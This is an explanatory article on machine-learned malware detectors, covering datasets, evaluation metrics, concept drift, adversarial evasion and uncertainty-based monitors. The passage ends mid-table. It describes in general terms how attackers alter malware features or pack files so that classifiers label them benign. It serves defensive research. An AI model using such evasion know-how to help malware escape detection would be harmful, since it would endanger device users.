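# Detecting concept drift and adversarial examples in malware classifiers, and whether one detector can do both

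## Machine-learned malware detectors and why they are monitored

Malware is software that harms the people whose devices run it, for instance by encrypting their files for ransom or sending expensive text messages from their phones. Antivirus products have long recognised it by signatures, which are patterns taken from known malicious files. Since at least 2001, researchers have also trained classifiers on files labelled malicious or benign (Anderson and Roth, 2018, *EMBER*). Such a classifier turns a file into a list of numbers (its features), computes a score from them, and labels the file malicious if the score passes a threshold. Static detectors read the file without running it, so they can stop a program before it has done anything. Dynamic detectors run it in an isolated environment and record its behaviour, which takes more time and computing power.

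A deployed malware classifier can fail in two ways that its own output may not reveal. The first is drift: software keeps changing after training, so the classifier must classify files unlike those in its training data. The second is adversarial examples, which are malicious files that attackers have altered until the classifier labels them benign. A monitor runs alongside the classifier and warns when its predictions should no longer be trusted. Researchers have proposed many of the same statistics for detecting drift and adversarial examples, which raises the question of whether one monitor can detect both.

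### From an Android app to a verdict

An Android app comes as a zip archive, the APK, which contains the compiled code and a manifest, a file in which the developer must declare what the app needs from the phone. *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) introduced a detector of the same name that extracts eight sets of strings from the manifest and the code. Four sets come from the manifest and list the hardware the app requests, the permissions it requests, the names of its components, and the intents it listens for (system messages, such as the one Android sends after a reboot). The other four come from the code and list calls to functions that Android protects with a permission, the permissions those calls actually use, calls that often appear in malware, and network addresses.

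Each distinct string in the collection becomes one yes/no feature, roughly 545,000 in all. An app is then a vector with a one for every string it contains and a zero everywhere else. Training gives each feature *s* a weight *w(s)*, and the score of an app *x* is a plain sum:

f(x) = Σ w(s), over all features s that x contains.

The verdict is "malicious" if f(x) exceeds a threshold *t*.

FakeInstaller, the largest malware family (a group of malicious programs with a common origin) in the Drebin data, shows how this works. Its members hide in repackaged copies of popular apps and send text messages to premium numbers during installation. The features that raise their scores most are a call to sendSMS, with weight 1.12, the permission SEND_SMS (0.84), the telephony hardware (0.57), a call to sendTextMessage (0.52) and the permission to read the phone's state (0.50). Together, these five add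 3.55 to an app's score, and its other features raise or lower the total. The method has trouble with Gappusin, a family whose members mainly download other malicious apps, because Gappusin apps have too few incriminating features of their own.

Later detectors often keep Drebin's features but replace the weighted sum. DeepDrebin feeds the same binary features into a neural network that estimates the probability that an app is malicious. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021) test DeepDrebin in *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples* and classify an app as malicious if that probability is at least 0.5.

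### From a Windows program to a verdict

Windows programs use the Portable Executable (PE) format, in which headers describe the file and sections hold its code and data. Anderson and Roth print the raw record of one program that first appeared in January 2017. It is 33,334 bytes long, imports 41 functions from Windows libraries, has no digital signature, and contains 170 readable strings, none of which is a web address. Its code section has an entropy of 6.37 bits per byte. Entropy runs from 0, for a single repeated byte, to 8, for bytes with no pattern, and a high value often means the content is compressed or encrypted.

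Some of this record converts directly into numbers. The byte value zero makes up 11.5% of the file (3,818 bytes), so the first of 256 byte-frequency features is 0.115. Names are harder to convert because nobody can list in advance every function that a program might import. The extractor therefore hashes them, using a fixed formula to assign each pair of library and function, such as KERNEL32.dll and GetTickCount, to one of 1,024 slots in the vector. This keeps the vector's length fixed, but different pairs can share a slot.

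The second version of this format has 2,381 features, and the *BODMAS* dataset of Windows programs uses it, according to the project's page, *BODMAS Malware Dataset*. *Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation* (Gravereaux and Islam, 2025) lists 1,280 features for imports, 256 for byte frequencies, 256 for local entropy, 255 for sections, 128 for exports, 104 for strings, 62 for headers, 30 for data directories (pointers to tables inside the file), and 10 for general facts such as file size.

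The usual classifier for these vectors is a set of gradient-boosted decision trees. Each tree puts the file through a series of comparisons, such as "is feature 700 above 0.3?", and outputs a number. The file's score is the sum of these numbers, mapped to a value between 0 and 1. Anderson and Roth trained 100 such trees on an earlier version of the features and found that classifying files that scored above 0.871 as malware caught about 93% of the malware while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.1% of the benign files.

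### Measuring the errors

Changing the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. The false-positive rate is the share of benign files that the classifier calls malicious, so 10 out of 1,000 is 1%. The false-negative rate is the share of malicious files that it misses. If it misses 60 out of 1,000, the false-negative rate is 6% and the detection rate, or recall, is 94%. When Anderson and Roth allowed a false-positive rate of 1% instead of 0.1%, the detection rate rose from 93% to 98%.

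The tolerable false positive rate depends on the setting. Arp and colleagues thought 1% was acceptable on a phone, where the average American user had 41 apps in 2012. At that rate, Drebin caught 94% of the malware. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) write in *EMBER2024* that many detection tasks need a rate below 0.1%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. If two malicious files score 0.9 and 0.4 and two benign files score 0.6 and 0.1, the malicious file scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average. AUROC can also measure how well a monitor works, with drifted or adversarial files in place of malicious ones.

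Unlike AUROC, precision depends on how rare malware is. Precision is the share of "malicious" verdicts that are right. If 100 of 1,000 files are malicious, a classifier that detects 94% of malware and wrongly flags 1% of benign files will flag 94 malicious files and 9 benign ones, so its precision is 91%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (the detection rate), which is 0.93 here.

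### Where the data and the labels come from

Four datasets recur in research on drift and evasion. The Drebin dataset came out with the detector of the same name. AndroZoo is a growing archive of apps crawled from Google Play and other app stores. The extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) puts its size at more than 22.6 million apps. Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues (2021) built *BODMAS* with the security company Blue Hexagon to obtain malware with reliable dates and family names. EMBER2024, the newest, contains the same number of files for each of 64 weeks, which makes it well suited to studying drift.

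| Dataset | Platform | Period | Size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drebin | Android | August 2010 to October 2012 | 123,453 benign, 5,560 malicious |
| AndroZoo | Android | 2010 onwards | over 22.6 million apps; studies draw samples |
| BODMAS | Windows | malware August 2019 to September 2020; benign files from 2007 on | 77,142 benign, 57,293 malicious |
| EMBER2024 | Windows, Android, Linux, PDF | September 2023 to December 2024 | 3,238,315 files |

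Most of the labels come from antivirus products. VirusTotal, a web service, runs a submitted file through about 70 of them and reports what each one found. Studies on AndroZoo commonly count an app as benign if no product flags it and as malicious if at least four do. They drop the apps in between, which make up about 9% of the archive by Kan and colleagues' count. A deployed detector must also classify those disputed apps, so the published error rates leave out some of the hardest cases. Human analysts label far fewer files. In BODMAS, they examined about 1% of the malware by hand.

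The votes also take time to settle. For the original *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) ended their sample in December 2016, partly because an earlier study had found that antivirus verdicts become stable only after about a year. For EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues queried each file within a day of its first submission and again at least 90 days later. They accepted a file as benign only if a scan at least 30 days after submission still detected nothing, and as malicious only if five or more unrelated products detected it. They found 6,315 malicious files that every product had missed at first. Scoring a detector against the first day's votes would have counted a miss on any of these files as correct.

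They kept these files apart as a "challenge set", and their own classifier also performed poorly on it. Its AUROC fell only from 0.997 on the ordinary test files to 0.954, but the area under its precision-recall curve fell from 0.997 to 0.572. Part of the precision-recall drop occurred because malware made up half of the ordinary test files but only about 2% of the challenge set. Rarity cannot explain the whole drop, because a similar classifier reached a precision-recall area of 0.899 in another test where malware was even rarer and came from 75 families absent from the training data.

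Because labels arrive late, a monitor can't rely on watching the error rate and acting when it rises. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) note that monitoring performance is generally considered more reliable than monitoring the data distribution. They monitor the distribution because performance figures are generally unavailable for malware. Li and colleagues add that the people judging a detector's predictions may lack labels that its trainers had.

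### Testing in time order

Researchers do have the labels, because they work with old files, but for years many of them misused them. The usual test was ten-fold cross-validation, which shuffles the files, splits them into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, then repeats until each part has been tested. Shuffling puts files in the training data that are newer than some of the test files. Malware comes in families, and training on one early member of a family can be enough for a detector to recognize later ones. In Drebin's own evaluation, which used random splits, the detector had difficulty detecting a family when it had no examples of it to train on, and ten examples raised the average detection rate by more than 25%.

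Pendlebury and colleagues laid down three rules for a fair test:

- Every training file must be older than every test file.
- Benign and malicious files must come from the same period. Otherwise a classifier may separate old apps from new ones, for instance by the Android functions available at the time, and pass for a malware detector.
- The share of malware in the test must match the share in the field, which they estimated at about 10% for Android.

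They then used 129,728 AndroZoo apps to measure how much breaking the rules raises a detector's F1 score. MaMaDroid, which models the order in which an app calls Android's functions, reached 0.97 in cross-validation on a mix with 90% malware, close to the conditions behind its published result of up to 0.99. With 10% malware, it scored 0.83. When it was trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, it scored 0.32. Drebin fell from 0.91 in cross-validation to 0.58 when trained on older apps and tested on newer ones. Kan and colleagues repeated the comparison on 259,230 apps, with test data up to 2018, and found that Drebin fell from 0.85 to 0.47 and DeepDrebin from 0.84 to 0.36.

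TESSERACT introduces Area Under Time (AUT), the average height of the monthly performance curve, to compare classifiers as they age. Monthly F1 scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give an AUT of 0.7. Over the two test years of the original study, the neural network aged better than Drebin's weighted sum, with an AUT of 0.64 against 0.58. The neural network did worse in the longer study, so the first ranking looks like a poor guide to which kind of model ages better.

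In *Is It Overkill?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested whether classifiers age because their feature lists become outdated. They used AndroZoo apps from 2015 to 2021, a period in which the number of distinct Drebin features grew from about 100,000 to 3.6 million. A model that they never retrained decayed, while models that they retrained every month held up. Updating the features at each retraining made almost no difference compared with keeping those from early 2015. Most of the decay therefore came from changes in how often familiar features occur and what they are associated with.

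Windows detectors seem to decay more slowly. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on Windows files from 2017 and 2018, where it reached an F1 of 98.6%. When they tested it on each month of BODMAS, its F1 stayed between 92% and 98%. New malware families caused much of the decline. A second classifier, trained on the first month of BODMAS, missed 43% of the malware from unseen families in October 2019, but only 3% of the other malware. Benign software drifts too. A third classifier, set to allow a false positive rate of 0.1%, reached 4.8% in February 2020, which would have given analysts far more harmless files to review.

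### Flags, alarms and the review budget

A monitor that works without labels can flag a single file whose prediction is doubtful, or raise an alarm when a batch, such as a week's traffic, differs from earlier data. Alharbi and Syed (2026) include both in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, a design for investigators who receive files in weekly batches. Their flag is based on a conformal p-value, which measures how unusual a file is compared with known files of its predicted class. Their alarm is based on tests that compare the week's files and scores with those from an earlier reference period.

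Neither output can replace the other. One strange file among 50,000 will hardly change the batch's statistics. If the share of a well-known malware family doubles from one week to the next, the batch has changed even though no file in it is strange.

Monitors usually use a hypothesis test to decide when to raise an alarm. The null hypothesis is that this week's files and the reference files come from the same distribution. The p-value is the probability, under that hypothesis, of a difference at least as large as the observed one. A permutation test estimates it by shuffling the two sets together and dividing them again at random. If 12 of 1,000 random divisions show a difference at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is about 0.012. The monitor raises the alarm if the p-value is at or below a significance level chosen beforehand, so this result would raise the alarm at a level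 of 0.05 but not at 0.01. A p-value above the level does not prove that nothing changed, because the test may have had too few files to detect a difference.

The significance level is also the false-alarm rate that the operator accepts. A weekly test at 0.05 will give two or three false alarms in a year without drift. Two monitors are comparable only if they have the same false-alarm rate, because one that raises alarms more readily will always look faster. Alharbi and Syed therefore plan to match the false-alarm rates and measure how many weeks an alarm takes to follow the start of a significant drop in performance.

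The practical limit on flags is the review budget, the number of flagged files that analysts can examine in a given time. EMBER2024 has 50,500 files a week. On a stream of that size, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary files raises about 500 false flags a week. If analysts can review only 100 files a week, a false-flag rate of 0.2% would fill the budget, so the rate must be lower to leave room for files that matter. Such a team can learn little from a detection rate measured at 5% or 10% false flags.

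After a flag, the operator can reject the prediction and treat the file as undecided, or pass it to an analyst, which uses part of the budget. An alarm does not point to a single file, so the operator needs to investigate what changed or retrain the classifier. Berruz Chungata and colleagues compared retraining at fixed intervals with retraining only after an alarm, across four types of classifier and 20 combinations of malware families. The two approaches had similar accuracy, but waiting for an alarm meant much less retraining.

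Retraining needs fresh labels, but perhaps not many. Yang and colleagues labelled 1% of each month's BODMAS files, added them to the older training data, and kept the F1 score above 97% in every month. Choosing the files that looked least like the existing classes worked only slightly better than choosing at random.

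## Drift, adversarial examples and the cases in between

What an operator should do after an alarm depends on which part of the data has changed. Statisticians describe the data by a joint distribution p(x, y), the probability of meeting a file with features x and label y (malicious or benign). It factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y)

In p(x)p(y|x), p(x) is how often files with features x turn up, and p(y|x) is the share of those files that have label y. In p(y)p(x|y), p(y) is the share of all files that have label y, malicious or benign, and p(x|y) is how often features x turn up among files with that label. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) call any change in p(x, y) between training and use "dataset shift" and sort the cases by which factor changes.

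Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays the same. Label shift, also called prior probability shift, is a change in p(y) while p(x|y) stays the same. Concept drift, in the strict sense, is a change in p(y|x).

### One feature, three kinds of change

A hypothetical detector uses a single feature, whether an app asks for permission to send text messages. Its training data contain 1,000 apps, 100 of them malicious. Sixty of the malicious apps and 90 of the benign ones ask for the permission.

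Covariate shift might occur if messaging apps become more popular and malware disguised as messaging apps becomes more common at the same rate. Label shift might occur if criminals release twice as many malicious apps of the same kinds as before. Concept drift might occur if criminals switch from malware that sends premium text messages to malware that steals bank passwords, while more benign apps start sending text messages to verify phone numbers.

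| Per 1,000 apps | Apps that ask | Malicious among them | Apps that don't ask | Malicious among them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | 150 | 60 (40%) | 850 | 40 (5%) |
| Covariate shift | 200 | 80 (40%) | 800 | 38 (5%) |
| Label shift | 200 | 120 (60%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| Concept drift | 150 | 15 (10%) | 850 | 85 (10%) |

The three changes call for different responses. After the covariate shift, the detector is still right that 40% of the apps that request the permission are malicious. After the label shift, that figure is 60%, but anyone who knows the new share of malware can compute it from the old figure without retraining. After the concept drift, the feature carries no information, so the detector needs other features and new labels.

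A monitor without labels measures only how many apps ask for the permission. It would detect the covariate shift and the label shift but could not tell them apart, since 200 in 1,000 apps ask for it in both cases. It would miss the concept drift. A real detector has thousands of features, and such a large change in the fraud business would probably show in some of them. But even with more features, as Tasche (2023) explains, joint distributions with the same feature distribution can't be told apart without labels, so an analyst has to assume something about how the data arose.

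Covariate shift and label shift are often defined by assumptions about cause and effect. Moreno-Torres and colleagues confine covariate shift to problems where the features determine the label, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. Label shift is confined to problems where the label determines the features, as a disease determines its symptoms. Malware fits either description, because what a program does makes it malicious, but its author's purpose also determines what goes into it. In practice several factors usually change together, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues leave out such combinations, which they call "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve".

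Malware researchers do not use these terms consistently. Li and colleagues chose "dataset shift" for their study of Android detectors because it is broader than concept drift, and they count evasion attacks as one form of it. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) repeats a distinction between "semantic shift", the arrival of new malware families, and "covariate shift", in which malware writers pack or further develop known families. *Tracking Concept Drift in Malware Families* (Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia, 2012) calls malware drift "virtual" because the data change but the concept of malware does not.

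### Programs and their features

The idea that malware drift is merely virtual makes sense for programs but not for their features. The problem space is the set of working programs, and the feature space is the set of vectors a classifier takes as input. A program that steals passwords is as malicious this year as last. But many different programs can share one feature vector, and the mix of programs that share it can change. In the invented example, the concept drifted only in the feature space. No app changed from harmless to harmful, yet the share of malware among apps that ask for the permission fell from 40% to 10%.

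Attackers exploit the same gap when they make adversarial examples. *Evaluating Feature Robustness for Windows Malware Family Classification* (Duby, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) describes the attack as a transformation t of a malicious program m. If φ is the feature extractor, the attacker wants φ(t(m)) to differ from φ(m) enough to cause a misclassification, while t(m) keeps the behaviour of m.

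The hard part for an attacker is keeping the malware's behaviour intact. Deleting the permission to send text messages would lower a FakeInstaller app's Drebin score by 0.84, but the app could no longer send the messages that earn its author money. Some feature vectors also match no possible file. For example, the 256 byte frequencies of a Windows program must add up to one, so raising one of them means lowering at least one other.

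A feature-space attack edits the feature vector directly instead of editing the program, as a problem-space attack does. This makes it much easier to run at scale, but it can fool the classifier with a vector that no working program has. Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues (2024), in *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions*, had to correct their altered vectors because some contained negative counts. They still preferred the feature space, partly because problem-space methods usually cover only a few safe kinds of edit, and partly because an earlier study had found that training against feature-space attacks can also protect against real ones when the features are well chosen.

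### Four questions and six hard cases

Drift is defined by how a population of files changes over time, and an adversarial example by a single file, its author's purpose and the classifier's mistake, so the two can overlap. Separating them takes four questions: who or what caused the change, whether the file lies far from the training data, whether the prediction is wrong, and whether the change shows in a single file or only in many.

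A monitor without labels has to infer errors and causes from the answers to the second and fourth questions, and this inference sometimes fails.

| Case | Cause | Far from training data? | Prediction wrong? | Where it shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A new Android version changes every app | Google and app developers | Slightly, in most apps | Sometimes | Mainly in the batch |
| A new malware family that the classifier catches | Malware authors | Often | No | Often in one file |
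| An old family that resembles benign software | No change | No | Often | Nowhere |
| A packer meant to defeat signatures also misleads the classifier | Malware authors, aiming at another defence | Depends on how much packed software was in training | Yes | In one file or the batch |
| Many authors copy one evasion tool | One attacker, then many | Perhaps at first, not after retraining | Until retraining works | Perhaps in one file, later in the batch |
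| An altered file lands among benign apps | An attacker | No | Yes | In the batch, if there are many such files |

The new Android version is the clearest case of drift. Similarly, Duby and colleagues count 69 low-level system functions that Microsoft added between the first release of Windows 7 and a later version of Windows 10, and three that it removed. The move from 32-bit to 64-bit programs also changed the features of software that did the same things as before. Singh and colleagues call this environmental evolution and include new compilers and libraries in it. Such a change can affect benign and malicious programs alike and leave the classifier's verdicts as good as before, but a batch test may still raise an alarm.

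A classifier can detect malware from a family it has never seen, so a novel file is not always a misclassified one. In October 2019, Yang and colleagues' BODMAS classifier still caught 57% of the malware from unseen families. A perfect novelty detector would have flagged all of these files, including the 57% that the classifier got right. Flags on correctly classified files help an analyst who wants to name new families, but they would take up most of the review time if the goal were to find mistakes.

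New and changing malware families contribute to drift. Chow and colleagues (2023) tested whether malware families are one of its causes on Android. According to Kalný and colleagues, Chow's team found that benign apps had very little effect on performance. That finding may not hold on Windows, where Yang and colleagues saw false positives rise well above the intended rate.

Conversely, a classifier can make errors on data that isn't novel. Bošanský and colleagues found families in both of their Windows datasets that were hard to classify although their distributions barely changed, for example because their feature vectors lay close to those of clean files. A drift monitor that doesn't flag such a family is working correctly, even though the classifier is failing on it.

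Packed malware is harder to classify as either drift or an adversarial example. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds code that restores the program when it runs. Duby and colleagues cite an estimate that about 80% of malware in circulation is packed. Packing rearranges the code, alters the file's headers and hides the list of imported functions, so it changes many of the features that static classifiers use. A classifier trained on packed malware may learn to recognise the packing instead of the malware. Packing can also change the labels that antivirus engines assign. When Duby and colleagues packed a sample of the password stealer Masad and submitted both versions to 27 engines, the packed version was given different names.

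A malware author who starts using a packer to evade signatures did not design the file to fool the classifier, so under a strict reading it is not an adversarial example. The classifier makes the same mistake whether or not the author was targeting it, and the file's features do not show the author's intent.

Singh and colleagues tested how much drift remains when malware is unpacked. They counted pairs of consecutive machine instructions in more than 3,500 unpacked samples from three families, spanning over five years. Similarity to an early variant stayed about the same over time, summary measures of the instructions were stable, and retraining a classifier on newer samples hardly improved its accuracy. They concluded that each family's protective layer and malicious code evolved independently, with the layer changing to avoid detection and the code changing little. Three families and one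 kind of feature can't establish a general rule, and the researchers warn against treating their result as one. The result does suggest that much of what a static detector registers as drift may be change in the protective layer.

The answers to the four questions change as the copied tool spreads, although the tool itself stays the same. The first file it produces is an adversarial example. Once hundreds of malware authors use it, its traces are part of p(x), analysts have labelled some of the files, and retraining can teach the classifier to recognise them. According to Bošanský and colleagues, when one malware author finds a new exploit or type of encryption that works, others are likely to learn of it and do the same.

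Some drift experiments use this case as their model. Kalný and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Jurečková and Jureček altered Windows malware with an adversarial generator to simulate drift with a known starting point. Their detector detected the change with 92% accuracy across six families. This is good evidence that it can detect the output of one evasion tool, but weaker evidence that it can detect drift caused by new compilers, functions or families, none of which the generator produces.

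A malware file altered so that its feature vector lands among those of benign apps is the worst case for a monitor that looks for unusual files. Its nearest neighbours in the training data are benign, the classifier labels it benign with high confidence, and its feature vector looks ordinary. Many such files together might increase the density of one region of the benign data enough for a batch test to detect, but a single targeted attack would not. An attacker may not always be able to get a file this close to benign apps and keep it working.

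### Drift as the work of adversaries

In both the packer and the copied tool examples, an adversary causes what looks like a trend. Some security researchers go further and attribute much of the drift in their field to adversaries. *Approaches to adversarial drift* (Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues, 2013) sets out this view for malware detection. Baqazi's university presentation of the same title summarises adversarial drift as changes designed to evade the classifier immediately or to make later evasion easier. An attacker can evade the current classifier by finding files it misses, and can make later evasion easier by corrupting the data used to train its successor.

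In their formal definition, the population has drifted whenever X_t differs from X_t′, where X_t(x) is the probability of meeting file x at time t and t′ is another time. The definition leaves out the adversary, who enters their account as the party releasing the new malware that makes up X_t+1. To show the effect of drift, they split a malware collection at mid-April into two periods with 60,000 malicious files each and compared evaluations that respected chronological order with evaluations that ignored it. They concluded that random cross-validation is unsuitable for security, five years before the original TESSERACT. As defences, they proposed correcting the most damaging errors quickly and using a separate classifier for each family, so that a campaign in one family would disturb the others less.

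Bošanský and colleagues take the related term "adversarial concept drift" from *Adversarial Active Learning* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2014) and explain it as the result of a feedback loop. Attackers can often test their files against the current classifier before releasing them, so the next period's malware depends on that classifier. In principle, then, drift is adversarial to the extent that a different classifier would have led to different malware. Operators can't check this directly, because they can't rerun the same period with another classifier.

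Other writers use the term more loosely. Duby and colleagues apply it to any drift that an adversary induces to thwart a classifier, and they simulate it by adding packed malware to their data. Cavallaro (2023) used it in a keynote on trustworthy AI for security, where he argued that the gap between programs and the features that represent them makes manipulation possible. Ceschin and colleagues (2020) write in *Machine Learning (In) Security* that drift intensifies the arms race between attackers and defenders.

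Even a monitor that could identify which factor of p(x, y) had changed could not determine whether the classifier was under attack. Moreno-Torres and colleagues point out that an adversary who works around a classifier can introduce any kind of dataset shift. But criminals may also cause shifts without thinking about the classifier. Releasing more copies of old malware causes label shift, and switching to a new kind of fraud can cause concept drift.

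No one has measured how much of malware's drift is adversarial. The prevalence of packing and the stable code that Singh and colleagues found beneath it both suggest a large share. But drift also comes from platform updates, changes in benign software and new malicious functions, which would all occur even if no classifier existed. Evasion is also largely aimed at antivirus products in general, so it need not resemble the attacks that researchers compute against one neural network.

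Researchers have mostly studied drift and adversarial examples separately. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) observes that most tests of evasion assume a fixed distribution of files and ignore how a classifier's weaknesses may change over time. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) warn in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* that when a detector adapts to drift, the robustness it learned on well-labelled files may not transfer to the shifted files, few of which have labels.

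### Do computed attacks resemble future malware?

If drift is largely evasion, adversarial examples computed today should look something like next month's malware. Bošanský and colleagues, mostly at the antivirus company Avast, tested this by adding predictions of future malware to a classifier's training data and measuring whether the classifier caught more of the real malware that followed.

They used two collections of Windows files. EMBER2018 has a million files dated by month, and they trained on three months and tested on the next. Avast's own collection has about 3.7 million files from July to December 2019, and they trained on four weeks and tested on the next. The baseline was an ordinary classifier retrained for every test period, which is harder to beat than one that is never retrained, because models decayed badly without retraining. On the Avast files, models trained in July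 and early August detected only 60% to 75% of the malware in some October weeks, while models trained in September detected over 95%.

They also trained an "upper bound" classifier whose training data included real malware from the test period. No defender could build this classifier, but its lead over the baseline shows how much perfectly predicting that malware would help.

One source of predictions was adversarial training. The researchers used full knowledge of the classifier to alter the feature vectors of known malware so that the classifier would err, then added the results to the training data. The retrained classifiers caught more of these altered vectors but were almost no better at detecting real future malware. One attack method raised detection on EMBER2018 by 1.2 percentage points in the best months when the permitted false-positive rate was low, but slightly reduced detection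 at higher rates. The other method did slightly worse than ordinary training on both collections. There was much room for improvement on EMBER2018, where the upper bound exceeded the baseline by about 5 points in the first months and by more than 12 in October.

The other source was a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks in which one produces artificial examples and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Despite the name, a GAN need not be used to attack a classifier. Bošanský and colleagues trained theirs to transform a malware family's samples from one period into samples resembling those from the next. They then applied the learned changes to current malware, including malware from other families, to imitate how malware authors copy one another.

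This comparison uses only the 100 most useful features and the 21 families in each collection whose distributions shifted most. The table gives the average change in detection rate, in percentage points, compared with ordinary retraining, with thresholds set for 1% false positives.

| Added to the training data | EMBER2018 | Avast, 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real malware from the test period | +5.9 | +7.0 |
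| GAN predictions | +1.3 | +3.2 |
| Adversarial vectors | −0.6 | +0.6 |

The GAN thus achieved about a fifth of the possible gain on EMBER2018 and almost half on the Avast files. In its best week, it gained 13 points. Its false-positive rate was less stable, however, reaching three times that of the ordinary classifier in the last test week on the Avast files.

On this evidence, malware changes in partly predictable ways, and the smallest change that evades a classifier is a poor guide to them. An attack algorithm searches for any change that makes the classifier err, whereas malware authors have to keep their programs working, reuse their tools and get past many products at once. Computed adversarial examples are therefore a poor substitute for drift in tests of a monitor, and a monitor's success on one should not count as success on the other.

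However, the experiment does not refute the idea of adversarial drift. The attacks stayed in the feature space and targeted a neural network that malware writers in 2018 and 2019 had never faced. The GAN learned from past changes, which already include whatever evasion had worked. Results from spam filtering give more support to the adversarial view. Bošanský and colleagues cite a study in which an ordinary filter's accuracy fell from 97% to 75% over four years, while one trained to anticipate an opponent stayed above 95%. Spammers can change their wording easily, so their changes may be closer to those an algorithm would compute.

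## Prediction confidence and model uncertainty

The cheapest monitor uses a number that the classifier already computes. A neural network that detects malware ends with a raw score z, the logit, which the sigmoid function converts to a value between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Developers usually treat the classifier's output p as the probability that the file is malicious. Files with p = 0.97 and p = 0.55 both get the verdict "malicious", but the second verdict is close to a coin toss. The confidence of a prediction is the larger of p and 1 − p, and the simplest monitor flags every file whose prediction confidence falls below a threshold.

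Low confidence can help detect drift or adversarial examples only if the classifier tends to be less confident when it is wrong, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that. Training adjusts the probabilities to fit the training files, but the network also outputs a probability, often an extreme one, for files that resemble none of them.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. Li and colleagues define this to mean that, for every probability q, a fraction q of the files assigned that probability are malicious. For example, about 900 of 1,000 files assigned a probability of 0.9 should be malicious. If only 700 are, the classifier is overconfident.

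The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N files into bins by probability and averages the gap between prediction and reality:

ECE = Σ (n_s / N) · |m_s − p_s|, over all bins s,

where n_s is the number of files in bin s, m_s the share of them that are malicious and p_s their average predicted probability. Suppose half the files fall in a bin with an average prediction of 0.9, of which 70% are malicious, and half in a bin with an average prediction of 0.1, of which 10% are malicious. The ECE is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1. Large bins dominate this average, and in most Android collections the largest bin holds benign apps that are easy to classify. Li and colleagues therefore also weight all bins equally. That raised DeepDrebin's error on ordinary test files from 0.006 to 0.104.

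Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. It divides every logit by a constant T, which developers choose to fit a validation set. With T = 2, a logit of 4 becomes 2 and the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.88. Scaling does not change how the files rank by confidence, so an analyst who reviews the 100 least confident predictions will still get the same 100 files.

Good calibration and good ranking are separate properties. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) give an extreme example in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*. A classifier that is right 92% of the time and assigns 92% confidence to every prediction is perfectly calibrated, but a team with a fixed review budget can't use its confidence to choose which files to review, because every file has the same score.

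### Uncertainty about the model itself

Entropy is another way to express how undecided a prediction is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of a two-class prediction is 1 bit when the predicted class has probability 0.5, 0.47 bits at 0.9 and 0.08 bits at 0.99. With a single classifier and two classes, entropy adds no information beyond confidence, because both rank files in the same order of uncertainty. Entropy is more useful when there are several models.

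Many settings of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well. Their predictions tend to match on files similar to the training files and may differ on other files. These differences are a sign of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too few similar training examples. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, such as when benign and malicious files share the same features, and more training data would not reduce it.

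Bayesian methods treat the weights θ as unknown. The posterior p(θ|D) describes how plausible each setting is given the training data D, and the prediction is an average over all settings:

p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, θ) p(θ|D) dθ ≈ (1/M) Σ p(y|x, θ_i)

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large neural network, so researchers average over M settings, often ten. They have several ways to obtain them:

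- **Monte Carlo dropout** randomly switches off some of the network's units for each prediction. The weights of a layer become W = M · V, where M is learned and V consists of random zeros and ones. Developers normally use dropout only during training.
- **Variational inference** replaces each weight with a bell curve and draws a new value for every prediction. Training maximises E_q[log p(D|θ)] − KL(q ‖ p(θ)), where q stands for the bell curves. The first term rewards a good fit to the data and the second keeps q close to a prior assumption about the weights.
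- **A deep ensemble** is a set of networks that developers train separately from different random starting weights.
- **Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD)** trains several networks together and adds a term to each update that pushes their weights apart.

All four multiply the cost of a prediction, and the last two also require training and storing several networks.

Once there are several predictions p_1 to p_M with average p̄, mutual information separates disagreement from shared doubt:

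MI = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_i)

The first term is the total uncertainty. The second is the average entropy of the individual models, which serves as the aleatoric part. Mutual information is high only if the models are individually confident and contradict one another. It cannot exceed H(p̄), because the subtracted term is never negative.

Five models might produce these outputs for three files:

| Outputs | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
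| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
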